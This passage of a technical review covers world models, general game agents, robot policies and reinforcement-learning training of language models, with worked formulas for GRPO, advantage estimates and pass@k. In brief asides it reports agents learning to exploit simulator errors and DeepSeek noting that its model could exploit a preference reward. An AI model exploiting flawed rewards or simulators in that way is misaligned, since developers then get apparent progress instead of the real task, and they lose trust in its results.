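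The test on natural scenes shows that SIMA 2 did not simply memorise the streets where it had practised. But Genie 3 generated both the training and the test worlds, so they may share faults. If objects in Genie 3 tend to drift towards the middle of the picture, for example, an agent could learn to rely on that in a street and benefit from it in a forest. The experiment doesn't test whether the improvement carries over outside Genie 3, such as to a commercial game or a real robot.

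If Gemini scored the test attempts as well as the practice, the scores have the same weakness as the ASKA scores, though a person could fairly easily check whether the agent had reached a red mushroom. The experiment would be more convincing if DeepMind gave a second copy of SIMA 2 the same amount of practice in ordinary games and then tested both copies in a new game.

### How errors add up

Each new frame depends on earlier ones, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose a model gets each frame right with probability 0.999, and that errors are independent. At 24 frames a second, a minute has 1,440 frames, and the chance that all of them are right is:

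$$0.999^{1440} \approx 0.24$$

Three out of four one-minute runs would contain at least one mistake. About 83% of eight-second runs would be free of mistakes, compared with only about 6% of two-minute runs. For 90% of one-minute runs to be free of mistakes, the model could make no more than about one mistake in every 13,700 frames.

Real errors aren't independent. If a door disappears, it may stay missing for hundreds of frames, and the model may then generate a plain wall to match. But many errors are harmless, such as a leaf changing colour when the agent is looking for a mushroom.

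Dreamer 4 limits the damage from prediction errors in three ways. It begins each rollout from a real recording, so errors from one rollout don't carry over to the next. Its dynamics model works from slightly noisy versions of earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in the frames it generates. It also predicts the clean frame directly instead of the change needed to reach it. Hafner and colleagues measured how much generated videos differed from real ones, and the finished design scored 57, compared with 124 for the same design using the older method of predicting the change.

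### Robots and cars

Developers of robots and self-driving cars use learned worlds for evaluation, planning and training. Evaluation is the least demanding use because the policy stays fixed. A policy that trains in a learned world can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using learned worlds to evaluate agents. The researchers adapted Veo 2, Google's video generator, to predict what four cameras would show as a two-armed robot moved. They let eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy act in the generated video for eight seconds at a time, on tasks such as putting a chocolate bar into a lunch bag. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials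 on real robots.

The simulator ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. A developer can therefore use it to choose between two policies, but not to predict how often the chosen one will work.

Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, then built matching scenes in the real world. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble, followed by changes of background, and that extra toys would cause the least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, this figure is based on very few data points.

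The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. In a safety test, the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" led the simulated robot to touch a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. Choromanski and colleagues reproduced these failures with real robots and props. Finding such problems in simulation first is safer, though a simulator that fails to reproduce a danger could give false confidence. Veo still had trouble with small objects and contact, and in one video a new object appeared as the gripper touched something else.

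Waymo (2026) built a world model on Genie 3 to simulate driving. The model generates both camera images and lidar, which are laser measurements of distance. In one example, the simulation starts with a recording of a vehicle driving the wrong way and continues with generated images as the Waymo car avoids it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses these worlds to train its driving system on rare situations. A company spokeswoman, quoted by TTNews, said they let Waymo explore situations its cars have never encountered.

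Simulation is useful for rare events such as near-collisions, which are dangerous to stage repeatedly. A learned model also has the fewest examples of these events to learn from, so its predictions about them are the hardest to check. Waymo explains why the model could be useful, but a test of its value for training would compare a driving system trained with the generated scenes to one trained without them.

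The Gemini Robotics experiment with Genie 4 is mainly about planning. According to The Free Press Journal, Gemini 4 Argon divides a task into steps and Genie 4 simulates them, so that developers can rehearse a robot's actions before trying them in the real world. A demonstration from Google DeepMind shows Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing draughts. These examples show how such a system could work, but not how often a plan that succeeds in Genie 4 also succeeds on a robot.

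| System | Use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | Training | 1,000 episodes in the real Minecraft |
| SIMA 2 in Genie 3 | Training | Higher scores in other Genie 3 worlds |
| Veo robot simulator | Evaluation | More than 1,600 trials on real robots |
| Waymo World Model | Training and testing on rare events | Company's description and examples |
| Gemini Robotics with Genie 4 | Planning | Demonstrations |

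Training inside a learned model has also worked for physical robots. DayDreamer (2022) used an earlier version of Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour. The robot kept collecting real experience as it learned, which could correct errors in its model, and the model had to cover only one body in one place.

### A world with nothing behind the picture

Unlike XLand, Genie has no record of where objects are except the pictures it has generated. If a cup has disappeared when the agent turns back to a table, nothing in the system can show that it should still be there. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns that an AI trained on inaccurate physics could become "very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation".

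Researchers can check results from a learned world model against the environment it imitates. Hafner and colleagues ran their finished agent in Minecraft, and Choromanski and colleagues compared simulated trials with real ones. A world model doesn't have to be right about everything if the policy trained in it works in the target environment. As a next step, Hafner and colleagues propose collecting a small amount of real experience after training and using it to correct the model.

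Hand-built simulators aren't perfectly accurate either. Choromanski and colleagues note that soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate, and that making a simulator look like a real scene can take experts months. A video model can add a new toy from a written request. For some tasks, a viewer can also judge success from the picture alone, for example by checking whether the agent has reached the mushroom.

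These replies work well when a real counterpart exists. They are weaker for DeepMind's larger ambition, quoted in The Indian Express, of "safe, infinitely variable simulations" for training robots and agents. Developers could not check every simulated world, so they would have to test the agent in a sample of real environments and hope that the sample included the situations where the simulator was wrong.

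### Does every general agent need a world model?

Gato learned to act without learning to predict its next observation. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cite Gato and PaLM-E as support for Brooks's view, but prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody trained it to make predictions.

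The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a particular next situation. Such a model doesn't need to generate images.

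The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations and at least two possible actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full situation and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then raising an alarm, or a choice between such sequences.

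The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. For $n$ greater than 1, its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such probability, with a limited error:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

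Longer goals require a more accurate model. For an action that works half the time, with $\delta$ at 0.1, the estimate is within 0.24 of the truth if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, and within 0.075 if it can handle goals with 101.

The proof relies on giving the agent a series of choices. For example, a robot that will pull a sticky door ten times can aim for the door to open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and its first action reveals which it has chosen. If a capable robot chooses "more than" when $k$ is 6 but "at most" when $k$ is 7, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. An observer can learn this from the robot's choices, without looking inside its network.

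Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

A second theorem shows that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The need for a world model therefore comes from goals that take several steps.

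The result doesn't apply directly to an agent like SIMA 2, which sees only the screen and struggles with long tasks. The assumption that every situation is reachable from any other can also fail in a real environment, since a robot that cracks a laptop screen can't undo the damage. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the case where an agent sees only part of its environment.

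Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to imagine the future or to plan. Richens and colleagues argue that the result removes a key reason for avoiding world models, because a general agent has to learn one anyway. But a capable enough agent trained by behaviour cloning could satisfy the theorem too, so developers still have to test whether training a separate world model helps. It helped in Minecraft, where Dreamer 4 made iron pickaxes far more often than agents that had only copied people.

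## Other game agents and robots, 2025 to 2026

Most of the evidence about SIMA 2 comes from DeepMind, so it matters whether other developers get similar results when they train a pretrained model to act. ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) and the chipmaker Nvidia have built general game agents, and robot makers use a similar method.

### Lumine learns one game and tries three others

ByteDance's Lumine (Tan, Li and colleagues, *Lumine*, 2025) is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. ByteDance trained it first on 1,731 hours of people playing Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy game, then on 200 hours of play paired with instructions and 15 hours paired with reasoning. Like SIMA 2, Lumine takes the screen as input and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It processes the screen five times a second and writes out its reasoning only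 when that seems useful.

SIMA 2's tests were mostly short, but Lumine can play for hours. It finished the first act of Genshin Impact's story in 56 minutes, compared with 78 for new players and 53 for experienced ones. Tan and colleagues then ran it in three games it had never played, with no further training.

Wuthering Waves is very similar to Genshin Impact, and Lumine completed its first two missions in 107 minutes, close to the new players' average of 101. The game came out after Qwen2-VL's knowledge cutoff, so Lumine probably had no prior information about it. In Honkai: Star Rail, which has turn-based fights, Lumine needed 7 hours for a chapter that took new players 4.7. It kept trying to jump across gaps, though the game has no jump. In Black Myth: Wukong, it couldn't complete longer tasks. The game hides the health bar while the player explores, so Lumine sometimes mistook the scenery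 for a cutscene and waited for it to end.

This is good evidence that skills carry over between similar games. It is weaker evidence of planning, because these games show the player where to go next with an on-screen marker. Lumine is described as an "open recipe", where "open" refers to the published method. ByteDance did not announce a release of the weights or recordings with it.

### Game-TARS and the problem of repeated actions

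ByteDance trained Game-TARS on many more games. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes training on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of play from about 500 games. Many of the players spoke their thoughts aloud, so the agent could learn from people's reasoning as they played, whereas Gemini wrote the reasoning for SIMA 2 afterwards. One version of Game-TARS starts from ByteDance's own Seed-VL-1.5 model and another from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Game-TARS also uses a keyboard and mouse. ByteDance did not announce a release of its weights or data.

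More than 90% of the actions in such recordings repeat the previous one, because players hold keys down. An agent can therefore predict most actions correctly just by copying its last one. ByteDance reduced this problem by giving each action a weight in the loss:

$$\omega_t = \gamma^{\,k_t-1}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of consecutive steps with the same action, including the current one. The first step of holding W counts fully, the second counts half and the third a quarter. With this change, the agent's overall accuracy at predicting actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on new actions rose from 12% to 39% and its success rate in Minecraft fights rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. The SIMA team had also found that accuracy at predicting players' actions was a poor guide to how well an agent played.

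Game-TARS played four browser games it had never seen, and its best run beat the best newcomer's score in two of them. The games paused while it chose an action, which removed the time pressure. In Minecraft, its success rate rose from 42% to 65% when ByteDance added 200 billion tokens from other games, then to 72% when it also added general image and text data and recordings of agents doing other computer work. The wider range of data probably helped, but each step also added more training, so the comparison has the same weakness as SIMA 1's test against specialists.

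### NitroGen reads the buttons from the video

Some players post gameplay videos that show their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a network to identify the pressed buttons, which it did correctly in 96% of frames. OpenAI's VPT had to infer key presses from their effects in Minecraft, but reading an on-screen controller works for any game.

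The team removed stretches where the player did little, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also hid the on-screen controller in the training images, since NitroGen could otherwise have learned to read the actions from it. NitroGen has about 500 million parameters and doesn't start from a language model. It uses SigLIP 2, a standard image encoder, and learns to output gamepad actions by behaviour cloning alone. It can't follow instructions or make long plans. Nvidia released the weights, the dataset and the software for testing.

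Unlike ByteDance, Magne and colleagues also compared their pretrained model with an identical network trained from random weights. For each of two games, they left the game out of pretraining, fine-tuned NitroGen on a limited amount of play from it, and trained the other network with the same data and computing budget. Pretraining raised the success rate by a relative average of 10% in a game with an angled overhead view and 25% in a 3D action game.

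With 30 hours of gameplay from the 3D game, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks specific to that game. During pretraining, the model seems to have learned skills that many games share.

But both networks learned by copying human play, so the comparison doesn't test an agent that learns by trial and error. Magne and colleagues also don't say whether the network they trained "from scratch" kept a pretrained image encoder. If it did, the experiment understates the value of pretraining.

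### Super Mario with and without pretraining

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the forecast's claim about random weights. They trained two agents by RL on part of the first level of Super Mario Land, rewarding them for moving forward. One was Qwen3-VL-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters that had received no demonstrations of the game, and the other was a small image network that started with random weights.

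The small network made slow progress when it could choose from all 22 button combinations. When Shi and colleagues cut the list to eight sensible ones, the network reached about the same best performance as the pretrained model, which did not need the shorter list. But the small network still needed roughly twice as many samples of play.

A factor of two is a small difference. The large model also writes a description of the screen and a line of reasoning before every move, so each sample takes far more computation. For a simple game that runs quickly, the small network may still need less computation overall. The two networks also have different designs, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

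After a little supervised training and RL on five levels, the larger model got almost six times as far as it had before training. It also improved by 23% on average in a different game, Super Mario Bros. Its scores on general tests of images and maths barely changed, whereas SIMA 2 had become noticeably worse at maths and science.

A network that starts from random weights can also benefit from another model's pretraining. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes a network with only 12.6 million parameters that learned to play Crafter, a simplified 2D game in the style of Minecraft. It first imitated a pretrained Qwen model and earned 8.96 different achievements per episode. After another 50 million decisions of RL training, it earned 18.48. The paper calls this training "from scratch", although the Qwen model it imitated had learned from human text.

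### An outside test, and games written by a program

In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Roblox and Pennsylvania State University compared NitroGen with their own agent on five games that their agent had not trained on. On a scale where 1 is best, NitroGen averaged 0.064. In the three games where they also report a score for random play, NitroGen scored about 0.06 and random play 0.03. The test is harsh because the games come with written instructions, which NitroGen can't read. But the result suggests that 40,000 hours of video are not enough to make an agent useful in a new game without fine-tuning.

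Their own agent, Script2Play, averaged 0.640. It started from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and was trained on 150 hours of play in Minecraft and Roblox, none of it by people. A language model wrote 41 small Roblox games and a scripted teacher for each. The teacher reads the exact position of every object from the game's code, but acts through the keyboard and mouse. A program keeps only the recordings in which the teacher succeeds, and Script2Play learns to copy the teacher from the screen alone.

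This resembles Clune's proposal to generate environments automatically, but with imitation instead of RL. Training on a wider variety of games helped in some cases and hurt in others. Versions trained without shooting games scored 0 in a shooting game. In a game about dodging, a version trained on shooting and dodging games scored 0.812. Adding games about running and jumping cut that score to 0.428, because the agent kept running forward and fell off.

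The need for separate training on actions may be shrinking. On a set of Minecraft tasks, Gemini 4 Argon, a general model with no special training for games, succeeded 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for Script2Play and 64.5% for Game-TARS. A year earlier, ordinary Gemini models had succeeded at most 7% of the time in SIMA 2's games. However, those games involved different tasks, and general models have been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft.

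### From a language model to a robot's joints

Google's RT-2 showed in 2023 that a vision-language model could output robot movements as text, but its largest version produced only one to three actions a second. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, adds a second, smaller network, called an action expert, to a pretrained vision-language model. The vision-language model interprets the camera images and the instruction, and the action expert uses the result to produce about a second of smooth movement at a time.

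It does this by flow matching, which NitroGen also uses for its gamepad. As in Dreamer 4, training mixes random noise with real data, in this case a demonstrated movement. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement (the movement minus the noise). To act, it starts with pure noise and takes a few steps in the predicted direction. If the noise for one joint is 0.8 and the right value is 0.2, the direction is −0.6, and each of NitroGen's 16 steps would change the value by about −0.04. The network can adjust all the joints together, without writing each number as text.

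Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides the work between two models. One plans, can look up information such as local recycling rules, and passes instructions to the other, a vision-language-action model that moves the robot and can write out brief reasoning before it acts. PaLM-E and RT-1 divided the work similarly in 2023. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also describes "motion transfer", a way of training on several kinds of robot so that one can use skills learned from another's data.

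### Practice beyond the demonstrations

A robot that only imitates will rarely do better than the people who controlled it. Physical Intelligence's method for going further, RECAP, adds practice with reward to a policy that already works. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes training a separate value function, $V$, which estimates how well an attempt is going. Each action then gets an advantage, which measures whether things went better or worse than expected:

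$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and loses one point for every step it takes. At first, $V$ is −60, a prediction of 60 more steps. Ten steps later, $V$ is −40. The advantage is $-10 - 40 + 60 = 10$, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction.

RECAP turns the advantage into a label, "good" or "bad", and trains the policy to predict actions with the label as an extra input. When the robot is running, the program always supplies "good". *ExToken* (2026) explains that this lets the policy learn from its own poor attempts as well as from demonstrations, because a clumsy movement is a useful example of "bad".

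A 2026 review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, reports that practice raised success at folding laundry from 60% to over 90%. The review is not very reliable on the method, because it wrongly states that RECAP discards failed attempts. Physical Intelligence says that, on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time. In both accounts, reward improved a robot that could already do the task.

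Much of the robot research in 2026 is about finding cheaper pretraining data, such as video that people record with cameras on their heads. In *HumanScale* (2026), the error in predicting robot actions fell steadily as this video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours. Prediction error is a weak measure, but *SWAM* (2026) also found that longer pretraining on human and robot recordings improved control on real robots in changed scenes. SWAM's version without this pretraining still starts from a pretrained video model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model trained from random weights would control a robot. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that adding new tasks and places along with more hours of video helped more than adding hours alone, which supports the forecast's emphasis on variety.

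### Where training from scratch is still normal

Legged robots usually learn to walk by RL in a simulator, starting from random weights. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics processor. Training for rough ground took about 20 minutes, and each simulated robot moved to harder terrain as it improved, much like the agents in Clune's POET. The policy then worked on a real robot.

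Swift, a drone-racing system that Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described in Nature in 2023, learned to fly a course in about 50 minutes of simulated training. It earned reward for progress towards the next gate and lost reward for crashing. It then won 15 of 25 real races against three champion pilots.

These tasks suit the old forecast because their simulators are fast and accurate and need little compute. A program can run thousands of simulated robots at once without drawing any images. Even at normal speed, 4,000 of them would collect a year of practice in about two hours. QT-Opt, an earlier robot system, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts, according to the review of vision-language-action models. At 20 seconds each, those attempts would take one robot more than 3,200 hours.

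As in XLand, the simulator can also calculate the reward from the positions it stores. The physics is fairly simple because a drone or a robot's leg is made of rigid parts. Developers can measure the simulator's remaining errors, as Swift's developers did with data from real flights, or vary friction and weight in training so that the policy copes with a range of values. Household tasks are harder to train in simulation, because a shirt can fold in far more ways than a leg can bend, and a program can't easily calculate whether a kitchen is tidy.

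Pretraining on text would also add little here. People rarely write down how to keep their balance, and a large model would be too slow for a racing drone that has to correct its course many times a second.

| System | Pretraining | Source of actions | Role of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Gemini | Human play, then its own practice | Refines a trained agent |
| Lumine | Qwen2-VL | Human play in one game | None |
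| Game-TARS | Seed-VL-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL | Human play in about 500 games | Not the main method |
| NitroGen | Image encoder | Web videos that show the controller | None |
| Script2Play | Qwen3.5 | Scripted teachers in generated games | None |
| Odysseus | Qwen3-VL | Its own play, after a little supervised training | Teaches most of the skill |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Gemini | Recordings from several kinds of robot | Not the main method |
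| π*0.6 | Vision-language model | Demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts | Improves a trained policy |
| Swift | None | Its own practice in a simulator | Main training method |

Swift had trained for that particular course and could not have followed a spoken request to fly somewhere else. A humanoid robot can combine the two approaches, using a vision-language-action model to select what to pick up and a controller trained from scratch to keep its balance.

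## Language models trained by reinforcement to act, 2024 to 2026

Game agents and robots need fairly small models because they have to act many times a second. A language model that writes code or searches the web can act more slowly, so developers can use their largest models. The most capable general systems of 2026 are pretrained language models that developers trained further by RL on tasks with tools, code and computers. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's flagship model as the product of years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment.

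When a user asks such a model to fix a bug, it writes a command, for example to open a file. A program runs the command and adds the result to the text the model receives, and the model writes its next command. In training, an automatic check, such as a set of tests for the code, then determines the reward. For maths problems, the model often writes its reasoning and answer in a single turn, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. The last stage of SIMA 2's training used verifiable rewards of the same kind.

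### Eight attempts at one problem

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

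If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. It compares the new probability of each attempt with the old one, $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)/\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)$, where $q$ is the problem and $o_i$ is the attempt, and maximises:

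$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta D_{KL}$$

The clip limits how far one update can go. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once an update has made a successful attempt 20% more likely. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself. OpenAI used a similar penalty to train its Minecraft agent, VPT.

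Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a wrong step in a solution that happens to end well also becomes more likely. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, usually trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory because the second network is typically about as large as the language model.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean. The advantage formula then gives 0/0, which programs treat as zero, so the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. A problem is therefore useful only if the model solves it sometimes but not always, which is also why XLand's developers filtered out tasks that were too hard or too easy.

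A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ gets at least one success in eight attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. This is 57% when $p$ is one in ten, and about 0.0008%, or one group of eight attempts in 125,000, when $p$ is one in a million.

A language model with random weights would do far worse than that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular three-token answer is about one in $10^{15}$. Pretraining raises the success rate enough for the model to earn rewards it can learn from, as it did for VPT in Minecraft.

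### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is the best-known case of RL applied directly to a pretrained model. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before starting RL, but DeepSeek skipped this step because it thought human solutions might limit what the model would try.

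The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. DeepSeek gave no reward for any particular way of reasoning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled 16 answers and took the most common one. The model's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

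The model did not learn from scratch in the forecast's sense, although DeepSeek calls this pure reinforcement learning. Its pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, and some answers that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted on the web. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select and improve.

To check whether reasoning copied from OpenAI's reasoning models explained the result, DeepSeek ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first of those models. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the same AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Copied text therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the model had still learned maths from people.

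The success of RL seems to depend on what a model learns in pretraining as well as on its size. DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, had failed, and the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek concluded that RL needs a sufficiently large base model, which is probably too simple. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Xiaomi used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter base model that scored 56.4% on the 2024 AIME.

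A smaller model can improve more by training on a stronger model's solutions than by RL. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL, and it scored 47.0%. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on solutions written with the help of DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor.

DeepSeek also tried the kind of search that AlphaZero used, without much success. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a sentence can continue in an enormous number of ways. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to judge whether a half-finished solution was going well.

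R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek fixed much of this in R1 by adding supervised examples and a reward based on human preferences. It used the preference reward only for the last 400 steps, because the model could learn to exploit it. Neither version used tools, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took a long time.

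### How much computation goes into RL

Few laboratories disclose how they divide computing between pretraining and RL. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL on 512 processors for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours. DeepSeek's figure for training V3, the model R1-Zero started from, is 2.8 million processor-hours, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). RL therefore took less than 4% as much computation as training V3.

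Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported a very different balance a year later. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company says it scaled RL up 20 times on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more computation than pretraining had. This doesn't show that every laboratory has made the same shift, because post-training can include steps other than RL and the ratio is easier to reach with a small base model.

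OpenAI may have relied heavily on RL too. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the outside analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL produced 18 months of gains. It also claims that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining.

The amount of computation is also a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. A pass or fail, when the model succeeds with probability $p$, carries at most this many bits of information:

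$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When an attempt is scored only as a success or failure, the result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that attempting a long task can take more than a million tokens, and estimates that RL on such tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per calculation as pretraining.

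That comparison somewhat understates the value of RL, because some bits are more useful than others. Learning that a whole program works may help a model more than learning which word came next in a web page. But the comparison still explains why nobody would want to use RL to teach a model English.

Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor got better results from RL when its model had reached a lower loss in pretraining. Pretraining therefore helps with more than the first few successes during RL.

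### Does RL add abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

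An invented example with two problems shows how RL can raise the score at one attempt and lower it at a hundred:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that in maths, coding and visual reasoning, models trained by RL did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when given enough attempts, often tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In their own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

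A model given hundreds of attempts might guess a numerical answer correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore took the hardest problems the base model solved in one set of school maths questions and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

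They also found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while RL seemed only to select from solutions the base model could already produce.

The group-relative advantage makes this result less surprising. Yue and colleagues' own runs used eight attempts per problem, so a problem the base model solves once in a thousand tries would almost never produce a success to learn from. Raising the number of attempts to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. These runs used only 2,000 training problems, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would change the outcome.

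The argument depends on what it means to be able to solve a problem. A chess program that moves at random could, in principle, play any of AlphaZero's games, but nobody would say it already knows how to play chess. Yue and colleagues answer that their base models succeed within at most about a thousand attempts, which is a realistic number. This is a good reply when a program can check every answer. Without a checker, a model that is right once in a thousand tries is of little use, and making it right most of the time is a gain in ability for anyone who has to rely on it.

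Some reported gains from RL may not hold up even when a model gets only one attempt per problem. When *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several RL-trained versions of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, most showed no meaningful improvement, and only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. But the starting model was small and had already learned from R1's solutions, so this is weak evidence about RL on large models.

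The disagreement continued in 2026. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the sceptical side, describing RL in its subtitle as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite, with gains at both one and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, provides teacher guidance on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned.

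The second result shows that training that includes RL can expand what a model solves. But the new reasoning comes from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new patterns from a stronger one.

Agents that use tools may be a different case. A model that runs its code and gets an error message receives information it could not have produced by thinking longer. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of repeated interaction may be what current methods lack. They tested only single responses, so their results don't settle what RL can add when a model acts over many turns. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't release the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't run the same test on those systems.

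### Language models play Pokémon

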